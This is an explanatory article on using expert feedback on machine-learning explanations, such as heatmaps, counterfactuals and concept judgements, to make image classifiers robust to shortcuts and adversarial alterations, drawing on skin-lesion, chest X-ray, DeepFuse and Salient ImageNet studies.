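# Using expert feedback on model explanations to make machine learning models more robust

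## What expert feedback on explanations is and what robustness means

Expert feedback on explanations is a way to correct a machine learning model by having subject experts judge the reasons for its decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Developers train a model on examples with known answers, then show a doctor, biologist or other specialist a display of what a particular decision was based on. The specialist marks what is unsound, and the developers use the marks to retrain or repair the model. They may want the model to be "robust" in either of two senses, that it keeps working when an accidental pattern in its training data disappears or that an attacker cannot fool it by tampering with its inputs. There is much less evidence that expert feedback helps with the second.

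### A patch that predicts the diagnosis

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion photographs, which researchers use to train cancer classifiers. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 19,298 photographs of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones from the archive. A coloured, elliptical patch appears in 8,973 of the benign photographs (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues describe the patches as colour calibration charts, while Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them band-aids. Either way, the patches have no bearing on whether a lesion is cancer. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, is called a shortcut.

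Nauta and colleagues trained a standard image network on the archive, then pasted patches into 361 test photographs of malignant lesions, excluding any where the patch overlapped the lesion. The network recognised 88.6% of these cancers before the edit and 19.1% after it. Filling the same areas with artificial skin did not produce the large drops, so the patches themselves caused them, not the loss of what they covered. Removing patches from benign photographs had a smaller effect, reducing the share the network classified correctly from 99.9% to 78.8%. The network evidently used the lesion too, but not enough to outweigh a patch.

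Ordinary testing would have missed this, since the held-out photographs come from the same archive and have the same patches in the same places. More labels would not have helped much either. If a dermatologist labels a benign photograph with a patch "harmless" and the model already predicts "harmless", training has almost no error to reduce, and the model goes on using the patch. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, call this being right for the wrong reasons. Another thousand labelled photographs from the archive would only confirm the rule that a patch means a harmless lesion, because every patch in the archive is next to one. Photographs of cancers with patches would contradict the rule, but the archive has none, so the dermatologist's remark "ignore the patch" gives the model information that the labels don't.

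That remark usually takes the form of a mask, in which an expert marks the parts of an input that are relevant or irrelevant. In this case, Rieger and colleagues made the masks with a program, without a dermatologist drawing them. The program cuts each photograph into segments and picks out those whose colour is far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. Nauta and colleagues reused the masks and found that some did not cover the whole patch. The skin-lesion work therefore tests the effect of a correction once it is available, using a colour rule in place of an expert.

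### The loop

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the model on labelled examples in the ordinary way.
2. Produce explanations for some of its decisions. For the skin classifier, these might show that the patch weighed heavily.
3. Have experts judge whether the decisions rest on sound grounds, and mark what is wrong if they do not.
4. Use the judgements to retrain the model or to correct it directly.
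5. Test the new model on cases where sound and unsound grounds lead to different answers, such as cancers photographed with a patch.

Developers can repeat the loop. Teso and Kersting call the interactive version explanatory interactive learning, in which a model shows its explanations, a person corrects them, and the model learns from the corrections.

The last step, testing the retrained model, is easy to skip but should not be, because without it a developer may wrongly think the problem is solved. Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over every patch in the training photographs and trained a new network on them. This network had never seen a patch, so it could not have learned that patches mean "harmless". Yet when they pasted patches into the malignant test photographs, its detection rate still fell from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suspect that patches were now so unfamiliar that the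 network's output became unreliable.

### Kinds of explanation, and whether to believe them

An explanation is produced by or for a model to show what a particular decision is based on. Four kinds matter most for expert feedback. A heatmap (also called a saliency or attribution map) scores each part of an input by its influence on the output, and might highlight a coloured patch in a skin photograph. A counterfactual is a version of the input changed just enough to change the model's decision, such as the same photograph without the patch, which the model now labels "malignant". A concept explanation scores how much each named concept, such as "irregular border" or "coloured patch", contributed to the decision. Written reasoning is an argument in words for the decision, which a language model can generate along with its answer.

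*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) also covers explanations that point to influential training examples, and rules that summarise a whole model.

Experts can only comment on what they see, so the value of their feedback depends heavily on whether the display is accurate. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a person thinks the decision should rest on, and faithful if it shows what the model's decision does rest on. It can easily be one without the other. A heatmap that highlights the patch the model uses is faithful but implausible, which gives the expert something to correct. If the heatmap highlights the lesion while the model in fact uses the patch, it is plausible but unfaithful, so the expert approves it and the model keeps using the shortcut.

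*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) gives a chest X-ray example that looks like the bad case. Woods and colleagues trained a network to find lung nodules and applied Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method. The heatmap highlighted the high-contrast edge of the nodule, a sensible place to look. They then computed a tiny change to the X-ray that completely altered the network's output, and the change did not overlap with the highlighted region. They conclude that the heatmap does not reliably represent what drives the output. That may be a little strong, since the regions a decision is based on need not be the ones where the smallest change would overturn it. But anyone who had approved the network because of that heatmap would not have known how easily its output could change.

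Methods that train on explanations also have this problem. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, explicitly assume that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, making them match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour into line too. If the explanations are not faithful, training might improve them without changing the model's decision rule.

### Robustness to attack

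An adversarial example is an input altered, usually imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness means keeping correct decisions when an attacker may alter inputs within a stated limit. The definition needs this limit because an unrestricted attacker could replace a photograph of a melanoma with one of a freckle. Researchers usually set the limit in one of two ways. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, no pixel may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Under an $L_2$ limit, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed $\epsilon$, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

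Ordinary training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ (the penalty for wrong or hesitant answers) as small as possible. Adversarial training puts the worst permitted alteration inside that average. Woods and colleagues give the standard formulation, which comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, t)\Big]$$

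Here $x$ is an input from the data $D$, $t$ is its correct label, and $S$ is the set of alterations $\delta$ that the limit allows. In the inner part, an attacker looks for the alteration that raises the current model's loss the most. In the outer part, the developer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that alteration. In practice the worst alteration is too hard to find exactly, so the training program approximates it by changing the input in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. It then updates the model on the altered input with the original label, and repeats this process throughout training.

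This procedure uses no expert. It assumes that changes within the limit are too small to alter what the picture shows, so the original label still applies. A person can contribute only when the changes are large enough to put the label in doubt.

### Robustness to a broken shortcut

Shift robustness means that a model still makes correct decisions when a shortcut no longer correlates with the label, which can happen without an attacker. For example, if the skin classifier treats calibration charts as a sign that a lesion is benign, it would start missing cancers at a clinic that puts charts next to every lesion. The change can be any size and clearly visible, as long as it has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

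Research on this aim goes by many names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list distributionally robust optimisation, invariant risk minimisation, shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals). They complain that researchers in each area mostly cite others in the same area.

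The patch shows why a model can have one kind of robustness without the other. Suppose a classifier outputs "harmless" whenever it detects a patch. An attacker limited to imperceptible changes cannot erase a large, vividly coloured ellipse or paint one in, so if the classifier detects patches reliably, those "harmless" outputs are very hard to change. However, it would also label a cancer harmless if the photograph included a patch. A classifier that ignores patches and relies on the fine texture of the lesion would avoid that error, but a faint pattern of noise over the lesion might still reverse its decision.

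Real models behave somewhat like this, though the pattern is clear only for $L_2$ limits and close to chance for $L_\infty$. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested twenty adversarially trained image networks, ten for each type of limit. In one test, which used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, accuracy fell when the background no longer matched the bird. It fell further than for an ordinarily trained network in all ten $L_2$ models and six of the ten $L_\infty$ models. In a second test with swapped backgrounds, the same was true of nine $L_2$ models and five $L_\infty$ models.

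Their analysis of a simple linear model explains the difference. In that model, an attack with budget $\epsilon$ can add at most $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ to the size of the error, where $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ measures the size of the model's weights. For an $L_2$ attack, this is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Suppose a genuine feature and a shortcut carry the same signal. A weight of 1 on the genuine feature gives a length of 1, while a weight of ½ on each gives about 0.71. Splitting the weight therefore reduces the error an attack can add, so adversarial training favours using the shortcut. For an $L_\infty$ attack, the measure is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so the shortcut brings no advantage. It does bring one if it is on a larger scale than the genuine feature, because a smaller weight on it then has the same effect on the prediction. A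 bright patch next to a subtle lesion may well be such a shortcut.

Moayeri and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave small photographs a faint red or green tint that correlated with the label, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the tint. The shortcut therefore improved adversarial robustness in this set-up, which they admit is contrived.

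This conflict does not always arise. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions in which training on $L_\infty$-altered inputs makes a model rely less on the shortcut. This happens when the shortcut is only moderately correlated with the label, or when the correlation is very strong but the genuine feature is easier to distinguish than the shortcut. Their theory covers linear classifiers and their experiments use synthetic data, so it is still unclear how often real image datasets meet these conditions.

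### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor measure of robustness to distribution shift because cases where the shortcut fails are rare. The usual remedy is to divide the test set into groups and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as one combination of shortcut and label, which gives four groups for the skin photographs. The figures below are invented.

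| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, patch | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Harmless, no patch | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| Malignant, no patch | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Malignant, patch | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

Average accuracy is 92% and worst-group accuracy is 20%. Removing the ten photographs in the fourth row would barely change the average but would raise worst-group accuracy to 80%, with no change to the model.

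This is a difficulty with the ISIC archive, where the fourth group, cancers with a patch, is empty. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy on the other three for a small network with ordinary training: 96.5% on harmless lesions with a patch, 55.9% on harmless lesions without one, and 79.6% on cancers. The gap between the two harmless groups is a sign of the shortcut, though both Heo and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues suspect that part of it may come from the patches appearing in easier photographs. The worst group is harmless lesions without a patch, so the worst-group score counts false alarms and leaves out missed cancers next to a patch, an error that could kill someone. Nauta and colleagues could measure those missed cancers only by pasting patches into the photographs.

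### Origins

The idea predates current neural networks. Teso and colleagues trace it to explanatory debugging, which Todd Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2010 and later built into an email sorter that showed users which words it relied on and let them adjust the weights. Ross and colleagues brought the approach to neural networks in 2017, with a training penalty for sensitivity to features that an annotator has marked irrelevant. Part of their motivation was a hospital model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because asthmatics had received better care. A doctor who could see what the model relied on would spot the mistake at once. Teso and Kersting's 2019 method, caipi, puts a person in the training loop and turns each correction into new training examples, although a program simulated the corrections in their experiments. In a proof of concept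 the same year, Woods and colleagues asked people to label images that an attack had visibly altered, then retrained networks on those labels. Ross and colleagues and Teso and Kersting wanted models that do not depend on shortcuts. Far fewer researchers have followed Woods and colleagues, who wanted models that resist attack.

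## Choosing what to show the experts and what to ask them

Different kinds of explanation reveal different mistakes, so the kind that developers choose limits what an expert can object to. A dermatologist with a heatmap can tell them that the model relies on the wrong part of a photograph. But she can't tell from the heatmap whether the model relies on the wrong property of the right part, such as a lesion's colour when its border matters.

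| Explanation | What an expert can say | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | "This region is irrelevant" | Which property of the region counts, and anything absent from the picture |
| Counterfactual | "This change should not alter the diagnosis" | Other changes that would also alter the decision |
| Concept explanation | "Coloured patches should play no part" | Cues that have no name on the list |
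| Written reasoning | "This step is false" | Whether the argument had any influence on the decision |

For images, heatmaps are the usual choice, and LIME and Grad-CAM are two common ways of computing them.

### How LIME and Grad-CAM compute a heatmap

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, needs only the model's outputs. A program divides the photograph into segments and makes many copies, each with a different selection of segments blanked out. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the visible segments:

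$$f(z) \approx w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_n z_n$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for a copy, and $z_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ is visible and 0 if it is blank. Copies that resemble the original count more in the fit. The segments with the largest weights $w_i$ make up the heatmap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skin classifier's output for "harmless" is 0.95 on the full photograph, 0.40 with the patch hidden, 0.80 with the lesion hidden and 0.25 with both hidden. The formula fits exactly, with a weight of 0.55 on the patch and 0.15 on the lesion, and an expert would see at once that the patch dominates. Now suppose instead that the output stays at 0.95 unless both are hidden, when it falls to 0.25. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives each a weight of 0.35, although hiding only one of them doesn't change the output. The heatmap would look much the same as for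 a model that adds up two moderate pieces of evidence.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), from Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues, uses the inside of the network. An image network converts a photograph into a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each with high values where some learned pattern occurs. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y$ for the network's score for the class in question. Grad-CAM first works out how strongly the score responds to each map, averaged over its $Z$ cells, then adds the maps together in those proportions:

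$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The program enlarges the result $H$ to the size of the photograph. Since the formula replaces negative values with zero, the display does not show evidence against the class.

Developers usually take the maps from the network's last convolutional layer. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses this layer because it highlights regions about the size of objects, which are easier for people to correct than the scattered marks around edges and corners that earlier layers give. However, maps from the last layer have low resolution. In a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the last grid is 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

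### Whether the highlighted regions are the ones that count

Both methods approximate a complicated function by a linear one near a single input. Woods and colleagues designed their X-ray test to find out whether that approximation is good enough. They reasoned that if a heatmap is reliable, an adversarial example should mainly change the pixels inside the highlighted region. In their test, a tiny change reversed a network's output without touching the region that Grad-CAM highlighted. They used 247 chest X-rays from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology, 154 of them with a nodule. The network found 66% of the nodules at a rate of five false positives per X-ray.

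LIME did no better than Grad-CAM. The segments it highlighted made no intuitive sense to Woods and colleagues, and the adversarial change did not line up with those segments either. However, they demonstrate all this on a single X-ray and do not measure the overlap, so we can't tell how often heatmaps fail in this way. The result also depended on the network. After they trained one to resist alterations, it took a larger and more concentrated change to move its output.

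Coarseness may explain part of the mismatch. An attack can spread a fine pattern of pixel changes across the whole X-ray, and a grid of large cells cannot show it. Heatmaps are therefore better suited to finding a large, visible shortcut like a calibration chart than a weakness an attacker could use. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), a short position paper, adds that people generally cannot see that someone has tampered with an image, so they depend on the heatmap to reveal it, but an attacker can manipulate the heatmap as well.

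### What a heatmap cannot express

A heatmap has one number for each location, so it can't distinguish between reasons that involve the same location. It highlights the lesion whether a classifier labels it malignant because it is dark or because of its diameter. If the model classifies a lesion as harmless because it lacks an irregular border, the photograph contains no border irregularity to highlight.

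Woods and colleagues studied a network that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, and found that the Grad-CAM heatmaps for "cat" and "truck" were almost identical for one photograph of a cat. They proposed showing altered images instead. A program changes the picture in whatever way most raises the score for a chosen class, and stops when the change reaches a set size. For a picture of a truck, raising the "truck" score opened a gap between the cab and the trailer, which suggests that the network had missed that gap in the original. For a dog that the network had labelled a frog, the "dog" version was redder and had more contrast. An expert could comment on either of these changes, which no heatmap could have shown.

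However, the changes in altered images look like static unless the network has been trained to resist attack. The network behind these examples, which had this training, classified 68.4% of unaltered test pictures correctly, against 92.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. This is a serious drawback because the expert would be commenting on a different and much less accurate model than most developers would want to use. The interpretations are also Woods and colleagues' own, and other viewers might read the same pictures differently.

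It helps to show experts both a heatmap and an image that exaggerates whatever the network's feature responds to. In one example from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), the heatmap covers a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the exaggerated image makes it clear that the feature detects wires. Singla and Feizi warn that even the pair may fail for cues with no particular location, such as a person's race or gender.

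### Four ways to answer

Drawing a mask takes the longest and gives the most detail, since it labels every pixel. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports that masks took 79.2 seconds per object for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The typical error is a bad outline. Sun and colleagues chose a training method that tolerates inexact or incomplete outlines, but people who tried their tool still complained that curves and areas near the edge of the picture were hard to draw. With a mask, as with a heatmap, the expert can mark a lesion as relevant but cannot say that its border matters more than its colour.

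Woods and colleagues had users press one of three buttons instead of drawing. Their interface shows a picture that a program has altered until the network strongly favours a wrong class, and the user marks it as "unchanged", "unsure" or "no longer the original class". One press carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information, none of it about location. But it does settle whether the original label still applies, which has to be assumed in ordinary adversarial training. Errors are likely to come from borderline cases, because two careful people may disagree about when a picture being changed from a cat into a truck stops being a cat.

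An expert can also accept or reject a counterfactual. She sees the photograph before and after the change and decides whether the change justifies a different diagnosis. A rejection is more useful to the developers than an acceptance because it gives them a new training example, the altered photograph with its original label. An acceptance can be misleading if the program changed several things at once. If it removed the patch and also roughened the lesion's border, the expert might accept the new diagnosis because of the border, and her acceptance would also count as approval of using the patch.

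When shown concepts, the expert decides whether the model should keep or discard each one, and each decision applies to every photograph. This takes the least effort per image, but a mistake also affects every image. Experts can easily discard a useful concept. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, point out that a flame is not part of a matchstick but is good evidence for one, especially when its glare hides the match. The question also has to name the class. In their data, mountains are irrelevant to the label "Alpine ibex" but essential to the label "volcano".

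### A budget for 500 images

The estimates below of how long these answers would take are based on published annotation times. Those times come from people marking everyday photographs, so applying them to medical images is an assumption, and specialists may well be slower. The estimates also assume one object per image and leave out the time needed to study the explanation.

Besides the 79.2 seconds for a mask, *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* reports 7.0 seconds for a box and 0.9 seconds for saying whether a given point lies on the object. *An Adaptive Supervision Framework for Active Learning in Object Detection* (2019) reports 3.0 seconds for clicking on an object's centre. None of these sources reports how long it takes to accept or reject a counterfactual. The nearest figure is the 9.0 seconds that *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) reports for checking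 a box someone else drew. The table's figure for a button press is the one second per class label from *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020), which is probably too short for judging a strange picture. The minute per concept is a guess.

| Answer | Time per answer | Time for 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 79.2 s | 11 h |
| Box and ten points | 16.0 s | 2 h 13 min |
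| Accept or reject a counterfactual | 9.0 s (assumed) | 1 h 15 min |
| Box | 7.0 s | 58 min |
| Click on the centre | 3.0 s | 25 min |
| One of three buttons | 1.0 s (assumed) | 8 min |
| Keep or discard ten concepts | 60 s per concept (assumed) | 10 min |

Cluttered images take far longer to annotate. *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* gives a figure of 239.7 seconds per image for full masks and class labels, with an average of 2.8 objects per image. At that rate, 500 images would take about 33 hours.

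A developer can save most of the time spent on masks by having the expert first accept or reject the explanation for every image, at 9 seconds each, and then draw masks only where she rejects it. If she rejects 20%, the total is about three and a half hours, compared with 11 for drawing a mask on every image. This saves time unless she rejects nearly 90% or more.

Collecting many rough answers from experts may also work better than collecting a few precise ones in the same amount of time. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) compared two training sets that each took about eight hours to label, one with point labels on 1,325 images and the other with full masks on 122. The point labels produced the better model. The experiment trained networks to outline objects, so it is only indirect evidence about correcting explanations.

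### Which cases to send to the experts

Reviewing only the model's mistakes misses correct predictions made for the wrong reasons, which the feedback is supposed to fix. In the skin archive, for example, the model classifies a benign lesion next to a patch correctly, but it does so by relying on the patch. Checking more than the mistakes takes time, however. One of the five professional developers Sun and colleagues interviewed wanted to check the heatmap for every image but normally had time only for misclassified ones, and sometimes not even all of those.

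Active learning, in which a program picks the cases for people to label, has a similar weakness. The program usually picks the cases where the model is least certain. A model that relies on a patch is very certain whenever it detects one, so the program passes over those photographs and the expert may never see the faulty explanation. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, argue that explanations chosen by the machine can therefore make the model look better than it is. They propose giving the expert a summary of the model's behaviour across all the data and letting her pick the cases that look suspicious. In their simulations this avoided the problem and did at least as well as the alternatives, but real experts might be worse than simulated ones at spotting suspicious cases.

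Another possibility is to choose cases by their explanations. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026), using networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. An expert says which nodes the network should rely on, and a penalty during training discourages it from using the others. One of their datasets contains random graphs with coloured nodes. The true label depends on a small attached pattern, but purple or cyan nodes in the training graphs also reveal it. The other dataset contains handwritten digits converted to graphs, with corner colours that match the digit in training but are random in the test.

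They compared four rules for choosing which graphs to correct: pick at random, pick those with the least certain predictions, pick those whose explanations were spread most evenly over the nodes, or pick those whose explanations were most concentrated on a few nodes. The last rule assumes that shortcuts are simple, so a network that has learned one will produce an explanation concentrated on a few nodes. Accuracy without the shortcut, averaged over four types of network, was as follows:

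| Graphs chosen for correction | Coloured graphs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.9% | 28.0% |
| Least certain prediction | 63.0% | 24.3% |
| Most evenly spread explanation | 58.9% | 28.7% |
| Most concentrated explanation | 59.3% | 28.3% |

Younesian and colleagues judge the last rule the most consistent, but these averages hardly differ from those of random choice. Results also varied widely between repeated runs with the same settings, with standard deviations of up to 27 percentage points on the coloured graphs. For one type of network, random choice was best on both datasets. They also found that the differences largely vanish when the budget is large. The known correct answer stood in for the expert throughout. For now, a random sample that includes correct and confident decisions seems a sensible default.

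Developers must also choose when to ask for feedback. They usually collect masks before training begins, when nobody yet knows which shortcuts the model will learn. In *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance*, Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026) instead had a simulated expert look at explanations during training and mark points where the explanations highlighted something irrelevant. Their method estimates the relevant region from these few points. It matched or exceeded methods that had the complete correct regions from the start, with fewer interactions. If real experts can place such points as quickly as the annotators in the budget above, the method would save them a lot of time.

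### DeepFuse, a correction tool tried by engineers

Sun and colleagues combined selection, marking and retraining in one tool, DeepFuse, and tested it with 12 people who build image networks, half academics and half from industry. The participants had to repair a classifier that labels the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. A third of the training photographs of men had a green star in the corner. In the photographs used for correction and testing, the stars were on the photographs of women. The classifier labeled 47.6% of the test set correctly.

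DeepFuse reduces the user's work by proposing answers. An object detector lists what the highlighted regions contain, such as people, bicycles or ties, and the user marks which of these are relevant. The tool then classifies each heatmap as reasonable or unreasonable and proposes a corrected outline for the unreasonable ones. The user only has to correct its mistakes. Participants took 25 minutes on average to go through 500 images, while drawing every mask would have taken about 11 hours.

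The corrected classifiers averaged 82.95% on the test set, a rise of more than 35 points. Ordinary fine-tuning without the participants' corrections reached 79.0%, so the corrections added about four points. The share of heatmaps that DeepFuse counted as reasonable rose from 79.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 89.55% with the corrections.

The test was also flawed because the stars were on women in both the correction set and the test set. A classifier fine-tuned on the first could do well on the second by learning that a star means a woman. A test set with stars on both sexes, or on neither, would have been more convincing. The reported significance is also doubtful because the comparison seems to count one uncorrected model as 12 separate results.

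### How reliable the answers are

Six of the 12 participants in the DeepFuse study said that deciding where a heatmap should be was subjective and asked for clearer rules, even though they were experts in networks and anyone can recognise a person in a photograph. Sun and colleagues expect this subjectivity to matter more in tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as diagnosing tuberculosis from X-rays.

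People's answers may also depend on the order in which they see good and bad explanations. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw a system's correct decisions first came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes themselves. But participants in that experiment could not correct the system. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) report two larger experiments, closer to the real task, with 713 people recruited online.

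Each participant saw heavily blurred photographs of faces with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had relied on, although there was no classifier. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 photographs. Every participant saw correct boxes in 60% of the photographs, but the order differed by group. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third group.

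The order of the errors made little difference. Participants' boxes covered on average 76% of the true face area in the rising and falling groups and 75% in the constant group. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs with a wrong box, where the answers of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the wrong box by 19%, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions of 40 photographs and believed that the classifier had been updated in between. The first session's error rate had no significant effect on how far they agreed with the boxes in the second, and all three groups' boxes covered 78% of the face area.

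The difficulty of the photograph mattered far more than order effects. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face area in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones. They also made good explanations worse. When the box on a difficult photograph was already perfect, their final answer overlapped it by only 67% on average. Such errors could harm training, because developers would be penalising the model for relying on the right region. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle, and their data support that for this task. Whether the same holds for radiologists who have plenty of time and a hard case is still unknown.

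Some of the research with specialists so far has examined how they perceive models. In *Human-in-the-Loop Learning Using Model Explanations and its Impact on Neuroradiologists*, Hagos (2024) ran a pilot study with neuroradiologists from several hospitals and found that learning from explanations improved their perception of models for detecting Alzheimer's disease. This finding does not show whether two neuroradiologists would mark the same region of a scan.

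Developers can check how much the masks depend on who drew them by having a second specialist draw masks for 50 of the 500 images, which would take 66 minutes at the COCO rate. They can then divide the area that both specialists marked by the area that at least one of them marked. If the result is low, the masks depend heavily on the specialist, and asking for rougher answers or agreeing on rules first might be wiser than collecting more masks. Developers could also have a trained lay annotator mark the same 50 images and compare those masks with the specialists' to see which questions need a specialist.

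### Extending a few judgements to 52,521 images

Singla and Feizi avoided drawing masks by asking people about the features inside a network, then using the network to mark where each feature appears. Their images came from 232 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

1. Take a network trained to resist attack, because people can interpret its internal features more easily. This one had 2,048 features in its second-to-last layer.
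2. For each class, multiply each feature's average strength by the weight that the network gives it for that class, and keep the five highest. This yields 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature.
3. Show crowd workers a description of the class, and the five photographs in which the feature is strongest, with heatmaps and exaggerated versions. Ask if the feature belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background.
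4. Have five workers judge each pair and take the majority. They judged 160 features to be separate objects or background, and therefore spurious.
5. For each pair, find the 65 photographs of that class in which the feature is strongest, and use the feature's heatmap in each one as a mask.

The 5,800 individual judgements produced masks for 52,521 photographs. Drawing one mask per photograph, at 79.2 seconds each, would have taken about 1,150 hours.

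The last step works only if a feature picks out the same thing in the 65th photograph as in the first. To check this, Singla and Feizi had workers compare the five photographs in which each spurious feature was strongest with the five of the 65 in which it was weakest. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), the majority said the heatmaps showed the same thing. The masks can also be used to test other models. An ordinary network identified drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Adding noise to any of the regions that workers had judged spurious, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

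The procedure can only find shortcuts that are among a class's top five features. More of the spurious features ranked fourth or fifth than in the top three, so a longer list would probably have revealed more. The masks are also approximate and may not cover the whole feature.

Singla and colleagues later extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images, and checked a larger sample, the 260 strongest photographs for each feature. Of the features that workers had judged to be part of the object, 96.48% passed, compared with only 86.83% of the spurious ones. So about one in eight of the features that a developer would want to remove had masks that did not reliably mark the same thing each time.

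## Retraining on altered inputs that experts have judged

If altering a photograph reverses a model's decision, and an expert confirms that the original label still applies, the altered photograph becomes a new training example. Woods and colleagues used this idea to make networks harder to attack. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) used it to stop networks from relying on shortcuts.

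### Smoothing the network first

The smallest input change that reverses an ordinary network's decision looks like faint static. An expert would therefore answer "unchanged" every time, and a program could give that answer instead.

Woods and colleagues traced the problem to how steeply a network's scores respond to its input. They measured this on a standard ImageNet network, which takes 150,528 numbers as input (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). On average, its score for a class changed at a rate of 0.051 per unit change in one of those numbers. If an attacker changed every number by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that helps the attack, the score could move by about 150,528 × 0.051 × 0.001, or 7.7.

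That is a lot, because the network converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function. If one class out of 1,000 has a score of 10 and the others have 0, its probability is 95.7%. If its score drops to 3.8, its probability falls to 4.3%. The estimate of 7.7 treats the network as linear, and in a check on real attacks the scores moved about half as far as this kind of estimate allows. But the attacker could double the change to the input without anyone noticing.

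Their remedy is to add a penalty on steepness to the ordinary loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\psi}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial y_v}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

Here $x_j$ is one of the $n$ numbers in the input, $y_v$ is the score for a class $v$ that the program picks at random, and $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising all 1,000 classes at once would need 1,000 extra calculations per image. Penalising one random class at a time was enough, and using up to eight made no difference in their tests.

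The penalty flattens the network's score only at the training images, so the score could still drop sharply a short distance away. For their most robust networks, the researchers therefore combined the penalty with adversarial training, which searches the neighbourhood of each image for weak points. They also replaced the network's usual activation function, which has a kink, with a smooth one.

### From an attack to a training example

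Once the network is smooth, the procedure has four steps.

1. Take a training image and alter it little by little. As long as the network still favours the correct class, each step lowers that class's probability. Once a wrong class is far enough ahead, each step makes the alteration smaller.
2. Keep the smallest alteration that puts a wrong class more than 50 percentage points ahead of every other class.
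3. Show the altered image to a person, who marks it as "unchanged", "unsure" or "no longer the original class".
4. Add the images marked "unchanged" to the training data under their original labels, and train a new network from scratch.

A person has to judge the altered inputs because of the 50-point lead. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the original label without checking it, but an alteration that makes a smooth network confident in another class may be large enough to turn a cat into a truck, and the original label would then be wrong.

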